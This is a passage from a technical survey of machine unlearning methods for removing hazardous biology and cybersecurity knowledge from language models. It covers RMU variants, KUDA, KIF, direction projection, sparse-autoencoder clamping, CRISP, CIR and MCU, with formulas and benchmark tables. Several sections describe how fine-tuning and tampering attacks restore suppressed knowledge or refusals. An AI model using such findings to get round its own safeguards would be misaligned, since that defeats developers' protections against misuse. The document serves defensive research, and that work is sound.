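where $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes and $r$ is how much more sensitive the loss becomes when the word is present. With $\eta = \nu$ and $r = 1$ this is about 35%, and it can never exceed one half. In practice too much noise also hurts, since accuracy on the altered questions rose with $\nu$ only up to a point and then declined. RNA has another drawback for open-weight models, which is that they relearn the hazardous knowledge faster. Flatter regions may make the model easier to train in every respect, including this one.

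### Newer variants that aim for cleaner answers

A model that produces gibberish when a prompt mentions a virus is unpleasant to use, and the gibberish reveals which topics its developer tried to remove. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to how crudely RMU disturbs activations. RMU pushes the whole activation, regardless of which features matter for the hazardous knowledge, so it also disturbs features shared with harmless text. The paper proposes disturbing features selectively.

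Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *KUDA* that models give random or incoherent answers because existing methods cannot alter the stored knowledge precisely enough. Li and colleagues chose which layers to train by trying different ones, whereas KUDA first runs a test to look for the layers that store the knowledge. It runs the model on a prompt, corrupts the input until the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the activation of one component at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. This identifies a group of neighbouring layers whose MLPs matter most, and training changes only the last matrix in each of those MLPs.

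The forget loss pushes activations on the forget set away from their original position, rather than toward a random target, so that the model can no longer connect a question with its stored facts.

To protect everything else, KUDA projects each update before applying it. A change $\Delta W$ leaves a layer's output on a harmless text unaffected if $\Delta W a' = 0$, where $a'$ is the layer's input activation on that text. If the columns of $N$ are orthonormal directions that no harmless activation uses, then the projected update

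$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\, N N^\top$$

satisfies this condition for all harmless texts at once. Real text uses nearly every direction a little, so a strict version would leave almost nothing to unlearn with. KUDA therefore relaxes the condition with a threshold, which a developer has to tune. K-FAC's factor $A^{-1}$ shrinks each direction gradually, while KUDA makes a cut.

Fang and colleagues report almost complete removal, with a drop in general ability of only 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. As intended, the projection left the gradients for forgetting and retaining nearly at right angles. They also tested more recent models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3. These results show good retention of general ability, but a loss that pushes activations away from their original values without specifying a target does not by itself ensure that the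 model will write something sensible.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, specify the answer explicitly. Their method, the Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF), finds a direction $d$ of length 1 that distinguishes activations on prompts about a subject from noise. While the model runs, a small module changes each activation $h$ to

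$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

With $\alpha = -1$, this removes the component along $d$ and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. KIF then trains the model's weights to prefer the module's refusals over the original model's factual replies. After that, the developer can discard the module, and the model still refuses in normal language.

On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, KIF scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.62 for model utility, higher than K-FADE's 0.85 and 0.57, though the figures come from separate experiments. KIF trains the model to refuse, whereas a model that never learned about the authors would invent an answer. KIF can still score highly on forget quality because the benchmark's test compares the probabilities that models give to prepared right and wrong answers, rather than the text they generate.

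Mahmood and colleagues also tried KIF on facts about real people and other subjects, using nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They claim true erasure in four, classify three as merely hiding the knowledge, and found two unstable. The reasoning models did worse overall, but a small Llama, one of the four ordinary models, was also classified as hiding the knowledge. They count knowledge as truly erased if the model rarely names the subject and gives the name little probability early in its answer. A model could do both and still have the facts in its weights. Neither experiment involved hazardous knowledge, where a forget set covers a whole field instead of a named subject.

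## Removing directions and features from activations

KIF's first step removes one direction from each activation and leaves all orthogonal components unchanged. Other methods rely entirely on this kind of edit for unlearning. They are appealing because they could be more precise than RMU, which disturbs the whole activation on hazardous text. If only a few directions carry the unwanted knowledge, a developer could remove those, keep the rest, and know exactly what the edit removed.

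### Projecting out a direction

Let $v$ be the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ an activation. Projecting $v$ out of $h$ gives

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, then $v \cdot h = 3$ and $h' = (5, 0) - (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $v$. The activation $(4, -3)$ does not change because it has no component along $v$. The activation $(8, 4)$ differs from $(5, 0)$ only along $v$, so it also becomes $(3.2, -2.4)$. Later layers therefore receive the same vector for both. This makes projection stricter than the rerouting loss, which a reversible rotation can satisfy. But if the same information also lies along other directions, projection leaves it there.

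The usual way to find $v$ is to compare activations on two sets of prompts. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, average the activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour, subtract the average for prompts that don't, and scale the difference to length 1.

### From an activation edit to a weight edit

A fixed projection needs no extra computation when the model runs, because the developer can multiply it into the weights once. Suppose a layer produces its output as $h = Wz$, where $z$ is the vector that enters the matrix $W$. Projecting the output gives

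$$h' = Wz - v v^\top W z = (W - v v^\top W)\,z$$

so replacing $W$ with $W' = W - v v^\top W$ has exactly the same effect. With the same $v$ as before,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -0.32 \\ -2.4 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both columns of $W'$ are at right angles to $v$, so the layer's output has no component along $v$, whatever the input. To keep $v$ out of a transformer's running vector, the developer has to edit every matrix that adds to that vector, including the one that turns tokens into vectors. Multiplying the subtracted term by a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the component along $v$ without removing it.

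Changing the weight matrix $W$ can reproduce projection only because projection is linear. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, and no change to $W$ alone can reproduce that. A matrix also cannot implement a conditional rule such as "remove this direction only when the text is about biology".

### Learning which directions to remove

One direction may be enough for a behaviour such as refusing requests, but a subject like virology probably needs several. PullBack and proJect (PB&J) is a method for learning these directions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for projections that most reduce performance on the forget set while changing the model's outputs on broad retain text as little as possible. The paper's version ran for eight rounds, with one projection per round,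 in layers 3 to 6.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PB&J lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 70% to 31%, while MMLU fell only from 64% to 63% and the conversation score stayed at 7.8 out of 10. However, biology accuracy returned to 64% after the most effective of the tests that altered the model's weights or activations.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) also learns its projections. It trains a matrix $Q$ with only a few rows and applies $P = I - Q^\top Q$ to the activations at selected layers. If the rows of $Q$ are orthonormal, $P$ removes all of their directions at once. Training raises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, with slightly more weight on the retain set.

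### Sparse autoencoders

A learned projection does not tell the developer what the removed direction means. Models represent more concepts than their activations have entries, so the concepts overlap, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation into a long list of numbers called features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

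$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j(h)\, v_j + b$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero, and $v_j$ is the direction in activation space for feature $j$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\hat h - h\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something specific, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

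To suppress a topic, a developer picks a set $S$ of features associated with it and clamps each one to a fixed value $-c$ whenever it is active:

$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S,\; f_j > 0} (f_j + c)\, v_j$$

With $c = 0$, this only removes the feature's contribution. With $c = 20$, it shifts the activation by 30 along $-v_j$ when the feature is active at 10.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on WMDP's biology questions with two of Google's small Gemma models. In one case study, they asked a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and clamped a feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. At about $-20$, it gave a particular wrong answer with equal confidence, while its scores on unrelated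 subjects stayed the same.

Zeroing the feature has no effect, which casts doubt on the idea of surgical removal, since zeroing should have been enough if the feature were the only carrier of the knowledge. The strongly negative value may work by pushing the activation somewhere the later layers cannot handle, much as RMU does. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the same triggers but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. On the newer model, Gemma-2-2B, unlearning became much weaker, so the choice of directions mattered. On the older model, random directions worked just as well.

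In 2024 the method did not beat RMU. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 to 50 features reached similar WMDP scores but reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, although it raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would need to change substantially.

### Clamping only when the topic comes up

The change that helped was to decide first whether a text concerns the unwanted topic at all. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported that a modified clamping procedure kept more harmless knowledge than either RMU or the original. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, developed dynamic SAE guardrails (DSG), which measure the share of a text's tokens that activate any of the selected features:

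$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f_j(h_t) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in S\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the guardrail clamps every selected feature on every token. Otherwise it leaves the activations alone. For WMDP, the developers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on the retain set, which means accepting that about 5% of retain texts will trigger the guardrail. The selected features are those with a much higher mean squared activation on forget text than on retain text, and 10 to 20 of them worked best.

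A single virus name in an otherwise unrelated question would raise $\rho$ only a little, so the guardrail might avoid the fault that Dang, Hoang and colleagues found in RMU, although Muhamed and colleagues did not test this.

Their comparison used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and counted only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The original model therefore scores 100%, and these figures can't be compared with ordinary WMDP scores. For each method, they chose the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% of the original MMLU score.

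| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping without a gate (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The gate accounts for much of the improvement. When Muhamed and colleagues left it out, strong clamping still suppressed the biology answers but lowered MMLU. However, the MMLU questions came from history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they are a weak test of damage to harmless virology, where RMU did the most harm.

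The method needs no gradient computations, only one pass over the data to collect feature statistics. It also worked without a forget set. The developers searched published descriptions of the features for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", clamped the top 20 results for each, and still outperformed RMU. However, the method requires an SAE, which takes a lot of computing to train, and good SAEs exist for relatively few models.

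### Who can switch the edit off

A company that hosts its own model can switch the guardrail on or off for each request, so one set of weights could serve the general public and approved users. Ostermann and colleagues consider this reversibility particularly important when safety is at stake, because an operator may need to turn a change on or off quickly. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continues research on such methods.

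The company can also keep the guardrail running while customers fine-tune the model and afterwards. Muhamed and colleagues tested this severely by fine-tuning Gemma on the WMDP biology test questions themselves. When they applied the guardrail only after fine-tuning, accuracy rose gradually with more fine-tuning. When they applied it only during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes over the questions, then began to recover. Applying it both during and after fine-tuning kept accuracy near chance for about seven passes.

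None of this helps once outsiders hold the weights, because they can run the model without the guardrail.

### CRISP: training the suppression into the weights

Developers releasing a model's weights cannot simply fold SAE clamping into them, because whether a feature is active depends nonlinearly on the text. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning instead. It selects features that are active much more often, and more strongly, on the forget set than on the retain set, then trains low-rank corrections to the model's weights with three losses. The first lowers the selected features' activations on forget text. The second keeps the model's activations on retain text close to the originals. The third does the same for 20 harmless sentences about the topic, to preserve fluency. The SAE only guides training, so the released model runs without it.

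The biology results below compare CRISP with RMU and ELM. "Harmless biology" refers to the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. Another language model graded the fluency of text on biological topics.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
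| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP's advantage over RMU is clearest on harmless biology, where Llama lost less than three points with CRISP and nine with RMU. This is good evidence that targeting selected features spares related knowledge. The advantage was smaller for cybersecurity. CRISP lowered Llama's WMDP score further, to 29.4% compared with 33.7% for RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about two points, while RMU left it unchanged.

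RMU was much more effective at unlearning here than in the guardrail comparison. One likely reason is that the Gemma model trained with RMU lost nearly 8% of its original MMLU score, whereas Muhamed and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 1%.

The features that CRISP selected are not specific to harmful knowledge. They respond to viruses, hosts, the spread of disease and vaccines, which also appear in harmless medical text. Two Gemma features had published labels about flowers and financial crises, but inspection showed that the flower feature also responded to text on viral replication, and the financial-crisis feature to text on poisoning and terrorism.

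CRISP lowers feature activations towards zero, an approach that achieved nothing in the 2024 case study. CRISP acts on many features in several layers, which may explain the difference in results. Training may also change the activations in ways the SAE does not measure. A feature near zero means only that the SAE's encoder no longer detects the topic, and the information could remain in some other form. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may remain, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction to future work.

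### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays in place

Fine-tuning might undo a projection built into a model's weights. Glass and colleagues tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two edits to the weights, one that suppresses the direction associated with refusing harmful requests and another that strengthens a direction associated with brief answers. Neither edit targets knowledge. They then fine-tuned every weight on ordinary instruction data, only about 0.1% of which was refusals.

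The first edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. But in every run with either edit, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights.

The row vector $v^\top W$ shows how both can be true. It determines which inputs make a layer add something along $v$, and a full projection sets it to zero. Fine-tuning gave it new values, larger than those it produced along a typical random direction. But the new row's cosine similarity to the original averaged only 0.07, so the layers now responded to different inputs. Fine-tuning did not restore the original connection, and the refusals must have come about largely in some other way.

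How much of each edit's effect survived depended on the training. Fine-tuning on the instruction data, which contained little to discourage short answers, preserved 73% of the brevity edit's effect on average, compared with 31% for the refusal edit. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the refusal edit kept 98% of its effect.

The result implies that a network can have several routes to the same behaviour, and that fine-tuning can strengthen the others when one is cut. Glass and colleagues did not trace these routes, so they cannot tell whether the models reused existing connections or built new ones. Refusal may be easier to restore than a body of facts, because the data contained examples of refusal. But PB&J's return from 31% to 64% suggests that projections aimed at knowledge have a similar weakness. Che and colleagues did not, however, measure whether the projections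 survived.

A developer who finds the edit intact in a fine-tuned model therefore cannot conclude that the safeguard still works. Applying the same projection again would remove only what fine-tuning had added along $v$. Glass and colleagues expect that this would not reverse the recovery, though they did not try it. They recommend testing the model's behaviour after any further training. Where the operator controls how the model runs, they also recommend steering it at inference time, because the operator can then compute a new direction from the fine-tuned model.

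## The case that shared directions matter more than the choice of space

Fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that K-FADE and PB&J had each suppressed, although one method limits changes to the weights and the other projects activations. A third position is that both failures have the same cause. Harmful and harmless texts share many of the directions along which a model's activations vary, and unlearning mostly disturbs these shared directions. Almost any later training also uses them, so it repairs them and restores the harmful knowledge. If this is right, which directions a method changes matters more than whether it works on weights or activations.

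### Damage that later training repairs

Sondej and Yang based this argument partly on 50 unlearning runs with Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the accuracy when the retain-set loss first rose more than 0.1% above its starting value. They continued unlearning past this point, then gave every model the same fine-tuning. Accuracy rose again, but at most to the level recorded at the 0.1% mark. Fine-tuning therefore reversed most of the forgetting that came with damage, but not the forgetting that had caused almost none. Deeb and Roger had let the retain loss rise by 5%, which could explain why they saw nearly all the forgotten knowledge return.

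The pattern is striking, but Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, and all 50 runs used variants of their own method. The damage may also not cause the fragility, since updates late in a run might do more damage and be fragile for some other reason.

The Paris and Madrid example suggests how damage could make unlearning fragile. Unlearning one capital also removed much of the other, and even distant facts overlapped with the update by around 8%. If unlearning mainly damaged the model's representation of "capital", fine-tuning on a sentence about Rome would repair it and restore the fact about Paris, even though the sentence never mentions France. In the same way, training on four-fifths of a set of independent facts could restore the remaining fifth.

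MUDMAN's disruption masking tries to avoid such damage by screening each weight separately. Sondej and Yang tested this kind of screening on the Paris update, using the fact about Rome to predict which changes would harm the fact about Madrid. The harmful changes formed stripes along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. We should expect this if an update is a sum of outer products $g\,a^\top$, since a large entry in $a$ affects a whole column and a large entry in $g$ a whole row. Within the stripes, the exact weights differed from fact to fact, so screening single weights missed many harmful changes. Masking whole rows and columns cut the ratio of unwanted to wanted unlearning from 33% to 5%.

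### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

A single entry of an activation usually helps to represent several things, so removing entries is still crude. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the method Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025, removes directions instead. For each MLP matrix it trains, it collects the incoming activations $a$ and the output gradients $g$ on the forget set. It then finds their means and leading principal components. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean activation scaled to length 1 and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the components, CIR computes

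$$b = a - (a\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \tilde a = b - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (b\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

and treats the gradients in the same way. The weight update is then

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t \tilde g_t\, \tilde a_t^\top$$

The projections in the previous section remove directions from the model's activations. CIR removes them only from the vectors that form the update, so the model keeps these directions and unlearning does not alter them.

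Suppose the activation is $(10, 1, 0)$ on the Paris sentence and $(10, 0, 1)$ on the Madrid sentence, where the first entry represents what the two sentences share. An ordinary update on Paris changes the layer's output on any text in proportion to the dot product of that text's activation with the Paris activation. This is 101 for Paris and 100 for Madrid, so the output on Madrid changes almost as much. After CIR removes the shared entry, the Paris vector used in the update is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the dot products are 1 and 0. A step 101 times as large then has the original effect on Paris and none on Madrid.

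Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though any number between 12 and 48 worked about as well. The components drift as the model changes, so Sondej and Yang recompute them after each pass through the forget set.

CIR treats representations that many forget texts share as irrelevant to what makes those texts harmful. This assumption is plausible when the goal is to remove a list of separate facts. Sondej and Yang expected it to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, where the harmful representation may itself appear in most of the texts.

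### The MLP-breaking loss

CIR filters updates, so a developer can use it with any forget loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's outputs. The best of these lowered the logit of each answer token. The model then stopped producing the answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions, whereas losses on activations prevented both.

They therefore started from the rerouting loss of Zou and colleagues and made two changes. First, they applied it to the output of each MLP before that output is added to the model's running vector, because MLPs are thought to store most of a model's factual knowledge. This improved the tradeoff between unlearning and damage by 40%, and layers 6 to 12 of Llama's 32 worked best.

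The second change was to replace cosine similarity with a dot product. If $m$ is the current MLP output and $m_0$ the original one, the MLP-breaking loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(m \cdot m_0)}{\text{average of } \|m_0\|^2}$$

The denominator stops layers with longer outputs from dominating.

The objection to cosine similarity is that it can fall while the original output remains. Suppose the original output is $h = (3, 4)$ and training adds $(-40, 30)$, which is at right angles to it. The result, $(-37, 34)$, has a cosine similarity to $h$ of only 0.10, so the rerouting loss has almost vanished, but the original vector is still fully present. The dot product with $h$ is still 25, and training can lower it only by reducing the component along $h$. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, cosine losses tended to make activations longer, and the dot product did much less damage for the same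 amount of unlearning. But a reversible rotation can satisfy either loss.

### How much knowledge returned

Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduces post-fine-tuning accuracy more than 30 times as much as rerouting does. This ratio depends heavily on the smaller reduction. If a baseline method's accuracy after fine-tuning is half a point below the original model's, a 15-point reduction is 30 times as large.

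*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute accuracies for the same method, model and question sets, and uses Deeb and Roger's 80/20 test to measure durability. Accuracy here means the average probability the model gives to the right option, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary WMDP scores.

| Questions | Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | MMLU |
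|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| | MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Biology | Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| | MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |

These results are strong evidence for CIR. Without CIR, fine-tuning brought the cybersecurity model back to within two points of its original score. The biology model unlearned with CIR stayed within five points of random guessing, and its MMLU score barely changed. Loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1% with CIR, compared with 13% and 36% in the runs without it, which reached a low score only by damaging the model that much.

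Sondej and Yang also compared methods under the same limit on damage, a 0.5% rise in loss, while searching for the best layers. In layers 6 to 12, cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning was 57.2% with the rerouting loss, 43.7% when they added CIR, and 37.4% when they also switched to the MLP-breaking loss. Adding CIR helped more than changing the loss, but both helped. Avoiding shared directions in the update is not enough on its own, since Xiao and colleagues found that CIR lowered RMU's cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning only from 54.6% to 50.5%.

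Some of the remaining cybersecurity accuracy may be guesswork. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions Sondej and Yang examined. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. A model could learn from the fine-tuning questions to prefer long answers, without recovering any facts.

The forget set made the task easier because it contained three short sentences for each question, written by a language model to state the fact that the question tests. RMU's biology forget set, by contrast, consisted of whole papers. Sondej and Yang deliberately left out unnecessary text and found that this greatly reduces damage. With such a list of facts, CIR takes only about one to two seconds per fact on one A100 processor. But Sondej and Yang expect that compiling the list would take experts in biology and cybersecurity a great deal of work,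 and that publishing it would be a security risk.

### Why large directions might recover first

Xiao and colleagues looked for the mechanism by following activations through unlearning and fine-tuning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be a token's activation in the original, unlearned and fine-tuned models, and let $v_k$ be the $k$-th principal component of the original activations on the forget set. The share of the change along $v_k$ that fine-tuning reverses is

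$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B mostly changed the first few components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The smaller components changed little, but fine-tuning reversed a smaller share of their change. NPO, RMU and MLP breaking showed the same pattern, even with CIR.

They offer two theorems to explain this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the original activations along $v_k$, the first theorem holds that unlearning moves activations along each component roughly in proportion to its variance:

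$$\mathbb{E}\big[((h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k)^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + \text{a small noise term}$$

The second holds that after $T$ steps of fine-tuning on similar text,

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose $cT = 0.05$. Along a component with variance 100, fine-tuning reverses $1 - e^{-5}$, or 99%, of the change. Along a component with variance 1, it reverses $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or 5%. Ordinary unlearning therefore puts most of its effect where fine-tuning can undo it fastest.

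By the same formula, 100 times as many steps would also reverse 99% of the change along the smaller component, so its recovery is only slower. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that small components might never recover. Gradients from different texts on a topic reinforce one another along large components, which reflect what the texts have in common, but tend to cancel along small components, which reflect what is peculiar to each text. Training on related facts therefore cannot rebuild the small components. This argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning on the missing facts themselves.

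The theorems also rest on the strong assumptions that the model is linear in its weights and that a weight change learned from one text moves the activations on every other text equally, without favouring any direction. The proof of the second theorem gives little detail on how the exponential rate follows from the size of the gradients.

A standard result about curvature puts the same formula on firmer ground. If fine-tuning minimises a quadratic loss with curvature $\kappa$ along some direction in weight space, each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining change by $1 - \eta\kappa$. The share reversed after $T$ steps is then

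$$1 - (1 - \eta\kappa)^T \approx 1 - \exp(-\eta\,\kappa\,T)$$

Xiao and colleagues use this version to explain why CIR works. Under K-FAC's approximation, the curvature is the product of an activation variance and a gradient variance, and CIR keeps updates away from directions where either variance is large.

### Minor Component Unlearning

The method that Xiao and colleagues built on their theorems, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), applies the projection inside the loss. Let $P$ remove the mean direction and the top principal components of the original activations. For MLP breaking, the loss for one token becomes

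$$\ell_f = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{Pm \cdot Pm_0}{\|Pm_0\|^2}\right)$$

If $m_0 = (10, 1)$, training can remove 99% of the ordinary dot-product loss by changing only the first entry. If $P$ deletes that entry, the loss depends only on the second. CIR filters the update that a loss produces, whereas MCU changes what the loss measures, so a developer can use both.

On its own, MCU lowered the MLP-breaking model's accuracy after fine-tuning only from 55.8% to 52.0% on cybersecurity and from 58.8% to 57.5% on biology, far less than CIR did. These results fit poorly with the theory, which would predict a larger benefit from moving the loss to small components. The benefit may be small partly because a weight update can still change large components when the loss ignores them, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

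MCU helped more when added to CIR. As a control in that setting, Xiao and colleagues varied which 32 directions they removed from the cybersecurity loss. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 31.6% when they removed the top components and the mean, 36.9% with the next 32 components, and 37.6% with random directions, about the same as the 37.2% without MCU. So the benefit came specifically from avoiding the largest directions. For biology, where they removed eight directions, the gap was only about three points.

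Small differences may be noise, because the held-out fifth contains only about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions. When MCU left the mean in place, biology accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

### Large directions and shared directions

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined changes to the weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned Llama for 50 steps on biology text from the forget set. Of the weight update within the components they analysed, 34% fell along the 50 largest components. The share was between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods, so unlearning and relearning concentrate on the same directions to a similar degree. It was about 6% for RepSelect, their successor to CIR.

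The largest components corresponded to broad words such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common English words such as "the", while the smaller ones responded to particular virus strains and laboratory techniques. The top 50 components also accounted for 36% of the variance in activations on retain text, which supports the idea that they are shared.

However, a large direction need not be equally important to both kinds of text. In the same paper, the ratio of forget variance to retain variance was about 4 for the largest components and only 1.3 to 1.4 for the smallest, so the largest were relatively more specific to the forget set. Changing them harms performance on retain text because they also carry a large absolute amount of retain variance. A developer who ranks directions by their variance on forget text is measuring this harm indirectly, and could measure it on retain text instead.

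### Where an update falls and how far it goes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested a related claim without using principal components. They argued that which weights unlearning moves matters more for how hard it is to reverse than how far it moves them. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation entering it, so fine-tuning on harmless text can hardly change a weight whose input is close to zero on such text. Earlier work had suggested that unlearning is harder to reverse when it moves the weights further from their original values.

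Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap, rates each weight in the original model by its size and by how strongly its input responds to each kind of text. If $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the average sizes of input $j$ on forget and retain text,

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squares of the changes that unlearning made to the weights, the score is

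$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

It is high when unlearning changed the weights that matter mainly for forget text and spared those that matter mainly for retain text.

Chen and colleagues computed the score for 30 unlearned models, covering five methods, three forget sets from TOFU and two sizes of Llama. They then fine-tuned each model on both the forget set and the retain set, and measured how much more readily it reproduced the forgotten answers. The rank correlation between the score and this recovery was $-0.78$, where $-1$ would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for distance in weight space was $-0.36$. One of the five methods was their own, which deletes weights that rate highly on a similar measure. Without that method, the correlations were $-0.74$ and $-0.10$.

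They also added random noise to the MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving it almost as far as their own method had. The noise caused very little unlearning, so fine-tuning had almost nothing to restore. The model would have passed as robust on a test that measured only distance or recovery, but its alignment score was less than a twentieth of their own method's.

The results are good evidence against distance, but weaker evidence for the details of the score. Three of the five methods spread small changes over many weights, and all three scored close to zero. Chen and colleagues concede that the score ranks such methods only coarsely. Much of the correlation may reflect the difference between these three methods and the two that delete weights. The models also learned TOFU's facts by fine-tuning, which tends to make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

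Good alignment did not make the knowledge unrecoverable either. On the smaller Llama, with 10% of the TOFU authors to forget, the paper's own method cut extraction strength to 0.06. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. Ten passes of fine-tuning raised it to 0.75. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the Qwen model's accuracy with this method stayed near 42% after one pass over retain text, while its accuracy with RMU rose from 48% to 55%. But the paper's method had also lowered MMLU accuracy from 79% to 67%.

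### How CIR resembles K-FAC

The idea of sparing directions that retain text uses is already present in K-FADE. The likeness follows from the two published formulas. Let $M = -\nabla_W \ell_f$ be the plain unlearning step for one layer. In terms of their eigenvectors, K-FAC's activation factor $A$ and gradient factor $S$ are

$$A = \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad S = \sum_j \beta_j\, w_j w_j^\top$$

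Here $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly activations vary along $u_i$, and $\beta_j$ does the same for gradients along $w_j$. Any update breaks down into pieces $w_j u_i^\top$, and $M$ contains the amount $m_{ij} = w_j^\top M u_i$ of each. Multiplying by the inverse factors gives

$$S^{-1} M A^{-1} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{m_{ij}}{\alpha_i \beta_j}\; w_j u_i^\top$$

Now suppose that CIR removes the top $k_a$ of the same activation directions and the top $k_g$ of the same gradient directions. Its update is

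$$P_g M P_a = \sum_{i > k_a,\; j > k_g} m_{ij}\; w_j u_i^\top$$

K-FAC divides each piece by the product of its variances. CIR sets a piece to zero if either of its directions is among those removed, and otherwise leaves it alone. If CIR removes the activation direction with variance 100 and no gradient directions, the multipliers compare as follows:

| Activation variance | Gradient variance | K-FAC | CIR |
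|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 10 | 0 |

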